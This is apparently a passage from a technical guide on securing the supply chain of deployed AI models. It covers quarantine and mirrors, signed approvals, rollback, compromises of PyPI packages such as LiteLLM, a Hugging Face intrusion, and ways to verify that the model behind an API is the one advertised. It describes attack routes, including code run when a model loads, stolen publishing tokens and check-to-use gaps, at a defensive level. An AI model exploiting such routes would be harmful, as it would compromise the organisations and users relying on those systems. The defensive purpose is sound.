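The first download should go to a quarantine machine that holds no passwords and has no connection to Larkfield's other systems. Engineers often load a model just to see whether it works, and that is when malicious code can first run. Turning off custom code does not reliably prevent this. In June 2026 Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library, that let a model's configuration file run code even with custom code turned off, as SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw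 ran attacker code* (2026) reports. The flaw exposed companies that had followed Hugging Face's advice.

Changing hubs doesn't avoid the problem either. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) report that models on ModelScope and OpenCSG can also come with code that runs while they load.

One machine downloads the files, and a second machine without internet access scans and runs them. A script like the impostor's would then fail to fetch its commands. The failed attempt would be a good reason to reject the model, because software that loads weights from a local disk does not need to contact an unknown website.

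Files that pass go into the internal mirror, where all of Larkfield's other computers get their models. Saraf and Balassiano recommend such copies for production systems because later changes at the source can't affect them. A mirror also protects against ordinary disruption. Hugging Face removes models that break its rules, and Stokel-Walker (2026) mentions in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Nvidia has bought the company. If Example Lab's model disappeared from the hub, Larkfield could still rebuild its assistant.

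Some mirrors automatically fetch whatever an engineer requests and keep a copy. These save bandwidth but offer little security, since one request for a malicious model makes it available to everyone. Larkfield's mirror should accept files only from the quarantine process, and the engineers who build models shouldn't have permission to write to it. The company also has to block its production servers from reaching the hub. Otherwise a forgotten line of code could bypass the mirror unnoticed.

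### Approval and the deployment check

Approval is a decision about particular files, based on the results of these checks. Suppose Larkfield has retrained its assistant as version 8, without the bad web pages from the recall. The engineer who built it requests approval, and somebody else reviews the scan, the safety tests, the licence and the list of parents. If satisfied, the reviewer signs the manifest of the whole release, and the registry records which service Larkfield may use the release in.

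A program on each production server, or in the system that manages the servers, then decides whether to load a release. It hashes the files, checks the signature, and looks up the release in the registry.

| What somebody tries to load in the customer chat | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| chat v8, as approved | Loads | The signature, hashes and approval all match |
| chat v8 with an edited chat template | Refused | The template's hash differs from the manifest |
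| A model an engineer trained last night | Refused | The registry has no entry for it |
| chat v7 | Refused | Larkfield withdrew its approval after the recall |
| claims v1 | Refused | Larkfield approved it for a different service |
| A backdoored model that the reviewer approved | Loads | The check covers approval, not behaviour |

Under this rule, the unregistered claims model from the recall example couldn't have been used on customers' claims until somebody registered it, so the rule also makes the inventory more accurate. To avoid shutting down services on the first day, Larkfield can run the check in a warning mode for a few weeks and register the legitimate models it finds.

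The company must also decide what servers do when the registry is unavailable. If they load models without checking, an intruder can defeat the control by taking the registry offline. If they refuse to load models, a registry fault can stop a restarted server from working. Larkfield could attach a signed approval to each release, valid for one day, that servers can check without contacting the registry. However, a server might then load a recalled model for up to a day after Larkfield withdrew the approval.

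### Rolling back

If version 8 starts giving customers wrong answers, Larkfield will want to return to an earlier version within minutes. The deployment check refuses version 7 because it contains the bad pages, so the operations team has to use version 6. Larkfield should identify and test this fallback in advance, because an old model may not work with the current server software.

The team also has to restore the files that belonged with the old model, because nobody tested version 6 with version 8's chat template. The document collection is harder to handle, since last month's copy may match the old model better but contain outdated policy terms.

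Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't undo harm already done. After the attack on the software package LiteLLM in October 2026, a user could return to the previous version in a minute, but the thief still had the passwords. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the Privacy Filter impostor on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password stored on it. A rollback plan should therefore list the secrets each server can read and say who will replace them.

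### A sample policy

Larkfield's rules could fit on one page:

1. Engineers may download models only from publishers on the approved list. The security team gets each publisher's account name and signing identity from a source outside the hub.
2. Every request must include a full commit identifier. "Latest" and "main" are not acceptable.
3. New models and software packages wait for three days after publication, unless the security team needs an urgent fix.
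4. The security team scans and runs new files on an isolated machine. It rejects pickle files and any code that nobody has reviewed.
5. Somebody other than the requester approves each release, using a hardware key. The approval covers every file, names the permitted service and expires after a year.
6. Production servers load models only from the internal mirror, and only with a valid approval.
7. Two managers together may override a refusal for 24 hours. The system records their names and reason.
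8. Operations staff keep an earlier approved version ready and practise returning to it every three months.

The three-day wait would have kept out the Privacy Filter impostor, which Hugging Face removed quickly, but it would have done less against Pluto's campaign, which ran for weeks. The override is worth having because staff who have no official way to handle an emergency tend to find a workaround and leave it in place.

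### Attacks through software packages

A clean model can still run on a compromised server. The program that serves the model depends on hundreds of packages, most of which Larkfield's engineers install from PyPI. Attackers who take over a popular package can reach its users without imitating anyone, because those users already trust the package and often install new versions automatically.

PyPI analyzed an early case involving machine learning, the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, the package behind many YOLO image-recognition models. Attackers got into the project's release process and published four versions that mined cryptocurrency. The first two came from the project's genuine build process and had valid signed attestations. The attackers uploaded the other two outside that process with a stolen access token, and these had no attestations. This difference helped investigators tell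 the two routes apart. A user who required an attestation would have rejected the last two versions but accepted the first two.

The attack on LiteLLM was probably the most consequential attack on a machine-learning package in 2026, judged by downloads. LiteLLM lets a program use more than 100 language-model services through one interface, and companies also run it as a gateway that stores their keys for those services. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions that stole passwords and keys. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of these versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them.

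The attackers had obtained LiteLLM's publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran on its own code. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from a compromise of Trivy on 19 March to LiteLLM on 24 March and another package, Telnyx, on 27 March. Attackers could also get into Larkfield's systems through its scanners, so the scanners should run at fixed versions and have no access to the company's signing or publishing keys.

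People who ran LiteLLM's official server image were unaffected by the attack because the image pinned every package to a fixed version, according to the company's statement in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* also concludes from the attack that risk rises when a published package doesn't match its public source code. An engineer who reads the code on GitHub may not be reading the code that PyPI delivers.

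LiteLLM then tightened its release process by moving releases to a separate repository, signing its server images and replacing its long-lived PyPI token with short-lived credentials tied to its build service. Attackers still compromised a release on 21 October. Park (2026), *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a Korean summary of the company's incident report, explains that they used a developer's stolen access token to edit the release procedure. The official build system then built the attackers' code, signed it and published it as version 1.107.0. Arghire (2026), *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the release and to approve it.

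A required approval adds little protection if an intruder can give it with stolen credentials. Larkfield's sample policy requires a hardware key because someone who steals a token from a log can't press the button on a physical device.

The public source code for version 1.107.0 was clean, but the attackers had built the package from their own repository, which added three files. A customer who compared the package with the official source would have found these files. A customer with a build record naming the source repository might also have detected the attack by comparing that name with the expected one.

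The October attack also reached users through server images, including those labelled "latest" and "main-stable". Anyone who started a server from one of these labels on Docker Hub between 11:47 and 14:20 UTC received the malicious version, unless the server specified the hash of an older image. The code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM, so installing the package alone could expose a machine's passwords. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the startup feature the code exploited. Park warns users to delete the malicious files before reinstalling, because the standard installer is a Python program and would run them again.

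Larkfield can defend against both kinds of attack with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package. PyPI notes that the command `pip freeze`, a common shortcut, doesn't produce a lock file because it records versions without hashes. An engineer who created a lock file during the October attack would have locked in the malicious version. The three-day wait guards against this, since PyPI blocked or removed the malicious LiteLLM versions within hours both times.

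The October attack also shows how waiting can delay security fixes. LiteLLM told users to stay on version 1.106.2 or earlier, but it was due to disclose a separate security flaw on 27 October, six days after the attack. Anyone who then waited another three days to install the fix would have been running software with a publicly known flaw. PyPI therefore recommends combining the wait with software that scans for known flaws and lets security updates through early.

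### The intrusion into Hugging Face

All these controls are designed for harmful files that strangers upload to the hub. In July 2026 an intruder broke into part of the hub's own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intrusion began with a malicious dataset and that the intruder gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces (programs hosted on the site), and it verified that its software packages and server images were clean.

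Outsiders couldn't inspect Hugging Face's logs, so they had to take most of this on trust. But Larkfield could have checked the files it depended on. Before July, it had recorded the hash of every file in Example Lab's model, so it could have downloaded the same revision again and compared the hashes. A match would have shown that the hub was still delivering the original files, at least to Larkfield.

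A company that had kept no hashes could ask a business partner for its hashes, or compare the files with a copy on another hub. A match between two hubs is weaker evidence, because one may have copied an altered file from the other. Few publishers provide signatures, but a signature would let even a first-time user check the files, as long as the publisher had made it with a key that Hugging Face didn't hold.

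These comparisons cover known files at known revisions. They wouldn't detect a later upload made with a publisher's stolen access token, since the hub would show it as an ordinary new version. Hugging Face advised users to replace their tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Outside the hub, only the publisher can reliably recognise an upload that none of its staff made.

### What official guidance asks for and how many follow it

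Government advice covers only parts of the route from download to deployment. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend signing and checking datasets, and Larkfield's deployment check applies the same routine to models. CoSAI reserves automatic rejection of models for its highest maturity level, so it evidently doesn't expect most companies to start there.

PyPI gives the most specific instructions, though only for packages. It tells developers to use lock files with hashes and to wait before installing new versions. It tells maintainers to require a review before publishing, use short-lived credentials, and protect every related account with a second login factor, preferably a hardware key.

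There is little direct evidence of how many organisations have internal mirrors, deployment checks or tested rollback plans. The best available figure concerns pinning. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally had about 1,700 installations a minute, which comes to roughly 258,000 during the 152 minutes of the March attack. The malicious versions had 119,000 downloads:

119,000 ÷ 258,000 ≈ 0.46

PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations of a single package fetched the newest version without a pin. This is a share of installations, not organisations, so a few companies with busy automated testing systems could account for much of it.

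The same calculation for October gives a lower share. Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI for 103 minutes and had about 49,000 downloads, a figure that Park attributes to the security company Wiz. At 1,700 installations a minute, those downloads would be 28% of all installations in that time. More users may have started pinning after the March attack, but LiteLLM's normal traffic could also have changed in seven months, and the two attacks happened at different times of day.

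## Verifying the model that is actually running

Larkfield's deployment check compares files on disk with the approved release, but the server answers customers using a copy of the weights in GPU memory. An intruder could replace the file after the check but before the server loads it, exploiting what security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. An intruder could also alter the copy in memory later.

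A server can close the first gap by reading the file into memory once, hashing those bytes and loading the model from them. If it hashes the file and then reads it from disk again to load the model, the file can change between the two reads, however fast the hash is.

### How long the hash takes

Engineers are tempted to skip a check that delays every restart. On an ordinary processor, Gan and Ghodsi needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte model, which is about 0.33 gigabytes a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take:

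1,000 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 3,000 seconds, or about 50 minutes

That rate is slow and comes from the slowest hash function tested. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* estimates that a processor would take 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which implies a faster rate.

| Rate | Basis | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 GB/s | Slowest processor result for GPT2-XL | 50 minutes |
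| 1.4–2.8 GB/s | Estimate for 10,000 models | 6–12 minutes |
| 64 GB/s | Limit of a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link, which carries data to the GPU | 16 seconds |

Publishers usually split very large models into many files, and a server can hash several at once if its disks can read them fast enough. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up about four gigabytes at four bits per weight, so hashing it at even the slowest rate would add only 12 seconds to a restart at Larkfield. The delay matters more to a company that runs much larger models and has to start new servers whenever demand rises.

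### Hashing on the GPU

Sentry, which Gan and Ghodsi presented in October 2025, hashes the weights after they are loaded into the GPU's memory. This removes the gap between checking and loading. It also suits servers that send data straight from storage to the GPU, bypassing the main processor, where hashing normally runs.

A standard SHA-256 hash has to process a file in order, because each step uses the result of the one before. Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at the same time and combines the results in a hash tree.

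The speed-up depends on the hash function. With SHA3, Sentry was up to 269 times faster than the CPU. With SHA-256, it was between 1.1 and 30 times faster on the same GPU, and up to 52 times faster on an A100 data-centre GPU. Modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, so Sentry's advantage is smaller. Most signing tools use SHA-256, so the SHA-256 figures are the relevant ones for most companies.

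Sentry can also check a training dataset while the training program reads it, up to 180 times faster than a processor. It adds up the hashes of the examples so that the total is the same even if the data is shuffled. But the total is complete only after the last batch. If someone has altered the dataset, the model will already have trained on it when the check fails, and the engineers will have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

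Several other gaps remain:

- The largest model tested had 1.6 billion parameters and fitted on one GPU.
- Sentry runs only on NVIDIA hardware.
- It hashes the weights, so the tokenizer and chat template need a separate check.
- Its tree hash differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, so the publisher has to sign the tree hash too.
- It doesn't detect changes to the weights after the check, unless the server repeats it.

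*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, by two researchers at Intel, proposes a similar design for Intel's GPUs. According to the paper, hashing a 100-gigabyte model on the GPU takes seconds instead of minutes. This is plausible, since a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link can move that much data in less than two seconds. However, the paper's sample code hashes the file and then reads the model from disk again to load it, which leaves open the gap that the design is meant to close. The sample also reports success without comparing the hash with anything if the engineer supplies no signers' keys. Larkfield could borrow the design but shouldn't copy the sample code.

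Both designs depend on a checking program that has not been tampered with. An intruder with full control of the server could replace that program with one that always reports success.

### Attestation by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) addresses this problem with hardware that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and signs a statement of what code was loaded. Intel's version, TDX, isolates a whole virtual machine from the cloud provider's management software and from other customers. NVIDIA supports isolation on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

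Suppose Larkfield rents a GPU server and wants to stop the cloud company's staff from reading or replacing its weights. It stores the weights there in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on a computer of its own. Each time the server starts, the two machines go through four steps:

1. **Measurement.** The processor hashes the software that will run in the isolated area, including the operating system and the program that serves the model. The GPU measures its own firmware.
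2. **Signed report.** Larkfield's computer sends a new random number. The processor puts this number and the hashes into a report, adds a public key that the isolated software has just created, and signs the report with a key tied to the chip. The GPU signs a report of its own.
3. **Comparison.** Larkfield's computer confirms that the signatures lead back to the chip makers and that the hashes match software Larkfield has approved. The random number shows that nobody has replayed an old report.
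4. **Key release.** Larkfield's computer encrypts the decryption key with the public key from the report and sends it. Only the isolated software can recover the key and decrypt the weights.

If an employee of the cloud company had altered the serving program, its hash would no longer match. Larkfield's computer would then withhold the key, and the employee couldn't read the weights. To tie the report to one model, Larkfield can write the model's hash into the approved software and have that software reject any other weights.

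The report describes the software as it was when the server started. An intruder who later exploits a bug in the approved software could still change what it does without changing the report.

Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out servers with isolated NVIDIA GPUs. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data that passes between the processor and the GPU, so it affects loading the weights more than long calculations inside the GPU. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that attestation ties a service to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The customer must also trust the chip maker's keys and firmware.

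Physical access is a more serious weakness. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone who can open a server can attach inexpensive equipment to its memory and defeat some of these protections. In some cases the researchers recovered the keys that sign reports, which would let an attacker forge a report for an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist such physical attacks.

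How much this matters depends on whom the customer suspects. A large cloud company guards its buildings, and a single dishonest employee may never be alone with the right machine. But the company that owns the server has all the physical access it needs, which matters if the customer suspects the company itself.

### Testing a service from the outside

Suppose Ashby stops running the assistant on its own machines and starts using it through Larkfield's API, which accepts questions and returns text. Ashby no longer has a file to hash. Larkfield could save money by switching to a smaller or more heavily quantised model, and Ashby could not detect the switch from any single answer.

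Ashby can still compare many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this comparison as a choice between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the API gives every possible answer to a prompt with the same probability as a trusted reference copy of the model, and the alternative is that the probabilities differ.

The tester collects answers to the same prompts from both sources. She measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same character, then computes a distance:

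distance = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the API's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

If pairs within each set agree at 30% of positions on average and pairs drawn from different sets agree at 25%, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.10. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the original, she rejects the null hypothesis.

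With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. The changes included quantisation and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical mark to the text).

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses that each offer one model) at nine companies, which claimed that each endpoint served one of four Llama models. The test flagged 11 endpoints and cost less than $1 per audit. Chance is unlikely to explain this result, since a 1% false-alarm rate would produce, on average, fewer than one false alarm among 31 endpoints.

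The test detects any difference in the output, including one caused by a badly implemented setting, so the flagged companies weren't necessarily cheating. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, apparently because their answers varied less than the original model's. For one model, the outputs differed from the original's about as much as Llama 3 8B's differ from GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, though according to the paper, Together AI didn't see the results before publication.

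### Newer audits

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 more cheaply or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. They found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular services with LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar.

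LLMmap identified a model other than the advertised one at 11 of the 24 endpoints. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In tests on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of those running the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. Errors at those rates would explain only about one of the 11 mismatches.

Still, the 11 mismatches aren't equally convincing. Four matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller trying to save money would have little reason to make that swap, so some of these may be errors in the tool or in how the service routed requests.

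A correct match doesn't guarantee normal behaviour either. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three services, but on medical exam questions the model scored about 37% through the resellers and 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause.

A provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests is harder to catch. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced a test that is more sensitive to such partial substitution than Gao and colleagues' method. The test compares each API answer with many answers from a local copy of the model. But honest providers also differ from one another, because they choose their own settings and add their own instructions. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that these added instructions cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers, and proposes comparing how models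 use software tools instead.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish a change of settings from a substituted model. A change of settings tends to make all of a provider's answers somewhat more or less probable under the claimed model, while a substitute produces individual answers with unusual scores. The tester uses her own copy of the claimed model to score how probable each answer is, adjusts for the shift that all the answers share, and counts those that remain unusual. An audit needs 200 requests, less than $0.16 in API fees and two to eight minutes on a GPU.

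API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 endpoints that the researchers judged honest. When they replaced 10% of answers with another model's, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. Under comparable conditions, the two older tests detected nothing once the researchers had allowed for the same range of honest settings. The company that developed API-TAIL made this comparison.

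All three weak results involved the previous release of the claimed model, and in one of them the test detected no difference even with 400 requests. Continuing to serve the previous release is one of the shortcuts a provider is most likely to take, so a passed audit is only modest reassurance. A failed audit also needs repeating, because at a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, an honest provider would have a 58% chance of failing at least one of 12 independent monthly audits.

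Ashby has no copy of Larkfield's fine-tuned model to compare with, but it can save several hundred answers on the day it approves the assistant and use them as the reference for Gao and colleagues' test. The test would show whether the service had changed since then, but not whether it was running the promised model to begin with.

### Rechecking recorded answers

Someone who has the weights can run a much stronger check by repeating the computation behind an answer. Rounding complicates this because it differs between machines and with the number of requests a server processes together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model gave 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the most probable token.

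*TOPLOC* (2025) verifies the running model by comparing values from inside it, with some tolerance for differences. As the model answers, the provider saves a compressed record of the largest values in its final layer. A checker later runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the values. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about four kilobytes for a 500-token answer.

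*TOPLOC* reports detecting changes to the model, prompt or numerical precision with 100% accuracy and no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold for all models misses small changes such as quantisation, but that the same records worked well when they calibrated a threshold for each model.

The paper's main method, Token-DiFR, needs no extra record. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the server adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same random seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token. In the experiments, their tokens matched more than 98% of the time.

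When the checker and the provider choose different tokens, the gap between the two tokens' totals on the checker's machine helps indicate whether rounding caused the mismatch. Suppose the checker's highest total is 7.31 for "claim", while the provider's answer contains "policy". If "policy" has a total of 7.29 on the checker's machine, rounding could easily have reversed the order. If its total is 4.10, rounding is an unlikely cause. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens because a slightly altered model usually picks the same token as the original.

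A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values as TOPLOC does but sends 25–75% less data for the same accuracy. The table shows roughly how many tokens each method needs for reliable detection.

| Change the provider made | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised the weights to four bits | 300 | 2–4 |
| Stored its working memory of the conversation in eight bits | 1,000–5,000 | 4–20 |
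| Used the wrong random seed | 100–500 | Not covered |
| Made the choice of tokens slightly more random | A few thousand, on matching hardware | Not covered |

Activation-DiFR can't detect the last two changes because it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could generate the text some other way, then run it through the correct model to produce valid records. This would save little money because the provider would still have to run that model.

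Token-DiFR is less reliable when the provider and checker use different hardware. In that case, it had trouble detecting the slight increase in randomness for one of the three models. Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that checkers can require an exact match if the provider records enough detail. Repeated runs gave bit-identical results when the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and number of simultaneous requests all stayed the same. The exception was some integer-quantised models, whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

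Most of these facts rarely change, so the provider would mainly have to log one extra number for each step. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the results of four types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor, so the checker doesn't need the same hardware. He tested it mainly on a four-billion-parameter model. With exact matching, the provider could no longer blame a mismatch on rounding error, but it would have to disclose much more about its systems.

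These methods are useful to honest providers too. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that stopped its servers from choosing the most likely tokens and made the model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The fault went undetected for weeks. Larkfield could replay a few hundred recorded answers every night and catch a fault like this by morning.

### Proofs for models that nobody may inspect

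A company that sells access to a secret model won't reveal the model's weights or hidden instructions, so customers can't recheck its answers. Zero-knowledge proofs could solve this, but they have been too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days.

Newer systems check less of the provider's work. *IMMACULATE* (2026) requires proofs only for requests that an auditor selects. For those requests, the provider proves how far its answers depart from those of the claimed model, rather than proving every calculation. In FlashProve-Next (Song, November 2026), the provider first publishes a commitment that fixes the weights, hidden instructions and settings without revealing them. After each answer, a background program proves that randomly chosen parts of the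 computation agree with the commitment, allowing for rounding.

Under the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. Song chose these limits because the usual ways of saving money, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, change nearly the whole computation. Lowering the limit to 10% would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6.

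Even a proof with fewer samples than the default took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song hasn't yet shown that this faster version keeps everything secret. The commitment also doesn't prove that the weights belong to the advertised model, because a provider could commit to the cheaper model from the start. Customers would learn only that the model hadn't changed since then, which would still be valuable if an independent evaluator had tested the model under the same commitment.

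### Choosing a method

| Method | Whom or what the customer must trust | What the provider reveals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | The chip makers, the approved software, whoever guards the building | Hashes of its software | Special hardware, some slowdown |
| Statistical tests | The reference copy or saved answers | Only its normal answers | Under $1 in API fees, sometimes a few minutes on a GPU |
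| Rechecking answers | Whoever repeats the computation | To the checker: weights, full prompts and, for Token-DiFR, the random seed | Up to about eight bytes per token for TOPLOC, plus a second run of the model |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The cryptography and the published commitment | Very little | Minutes of GPU time even for a tiny model |

Ashby can start with statistical tests because they don't need Larkfield's cooperation. If the contract is valuable enough, Ashby could also require Larkfield to give the weights to an outside auditor, who would recheck some answers. Ashby should pick those answers from its own records after Larkfield has returned them. If Larkfield knew in advance which requests would be checked, it could use the promised model for those and a cheaper one for the rest.
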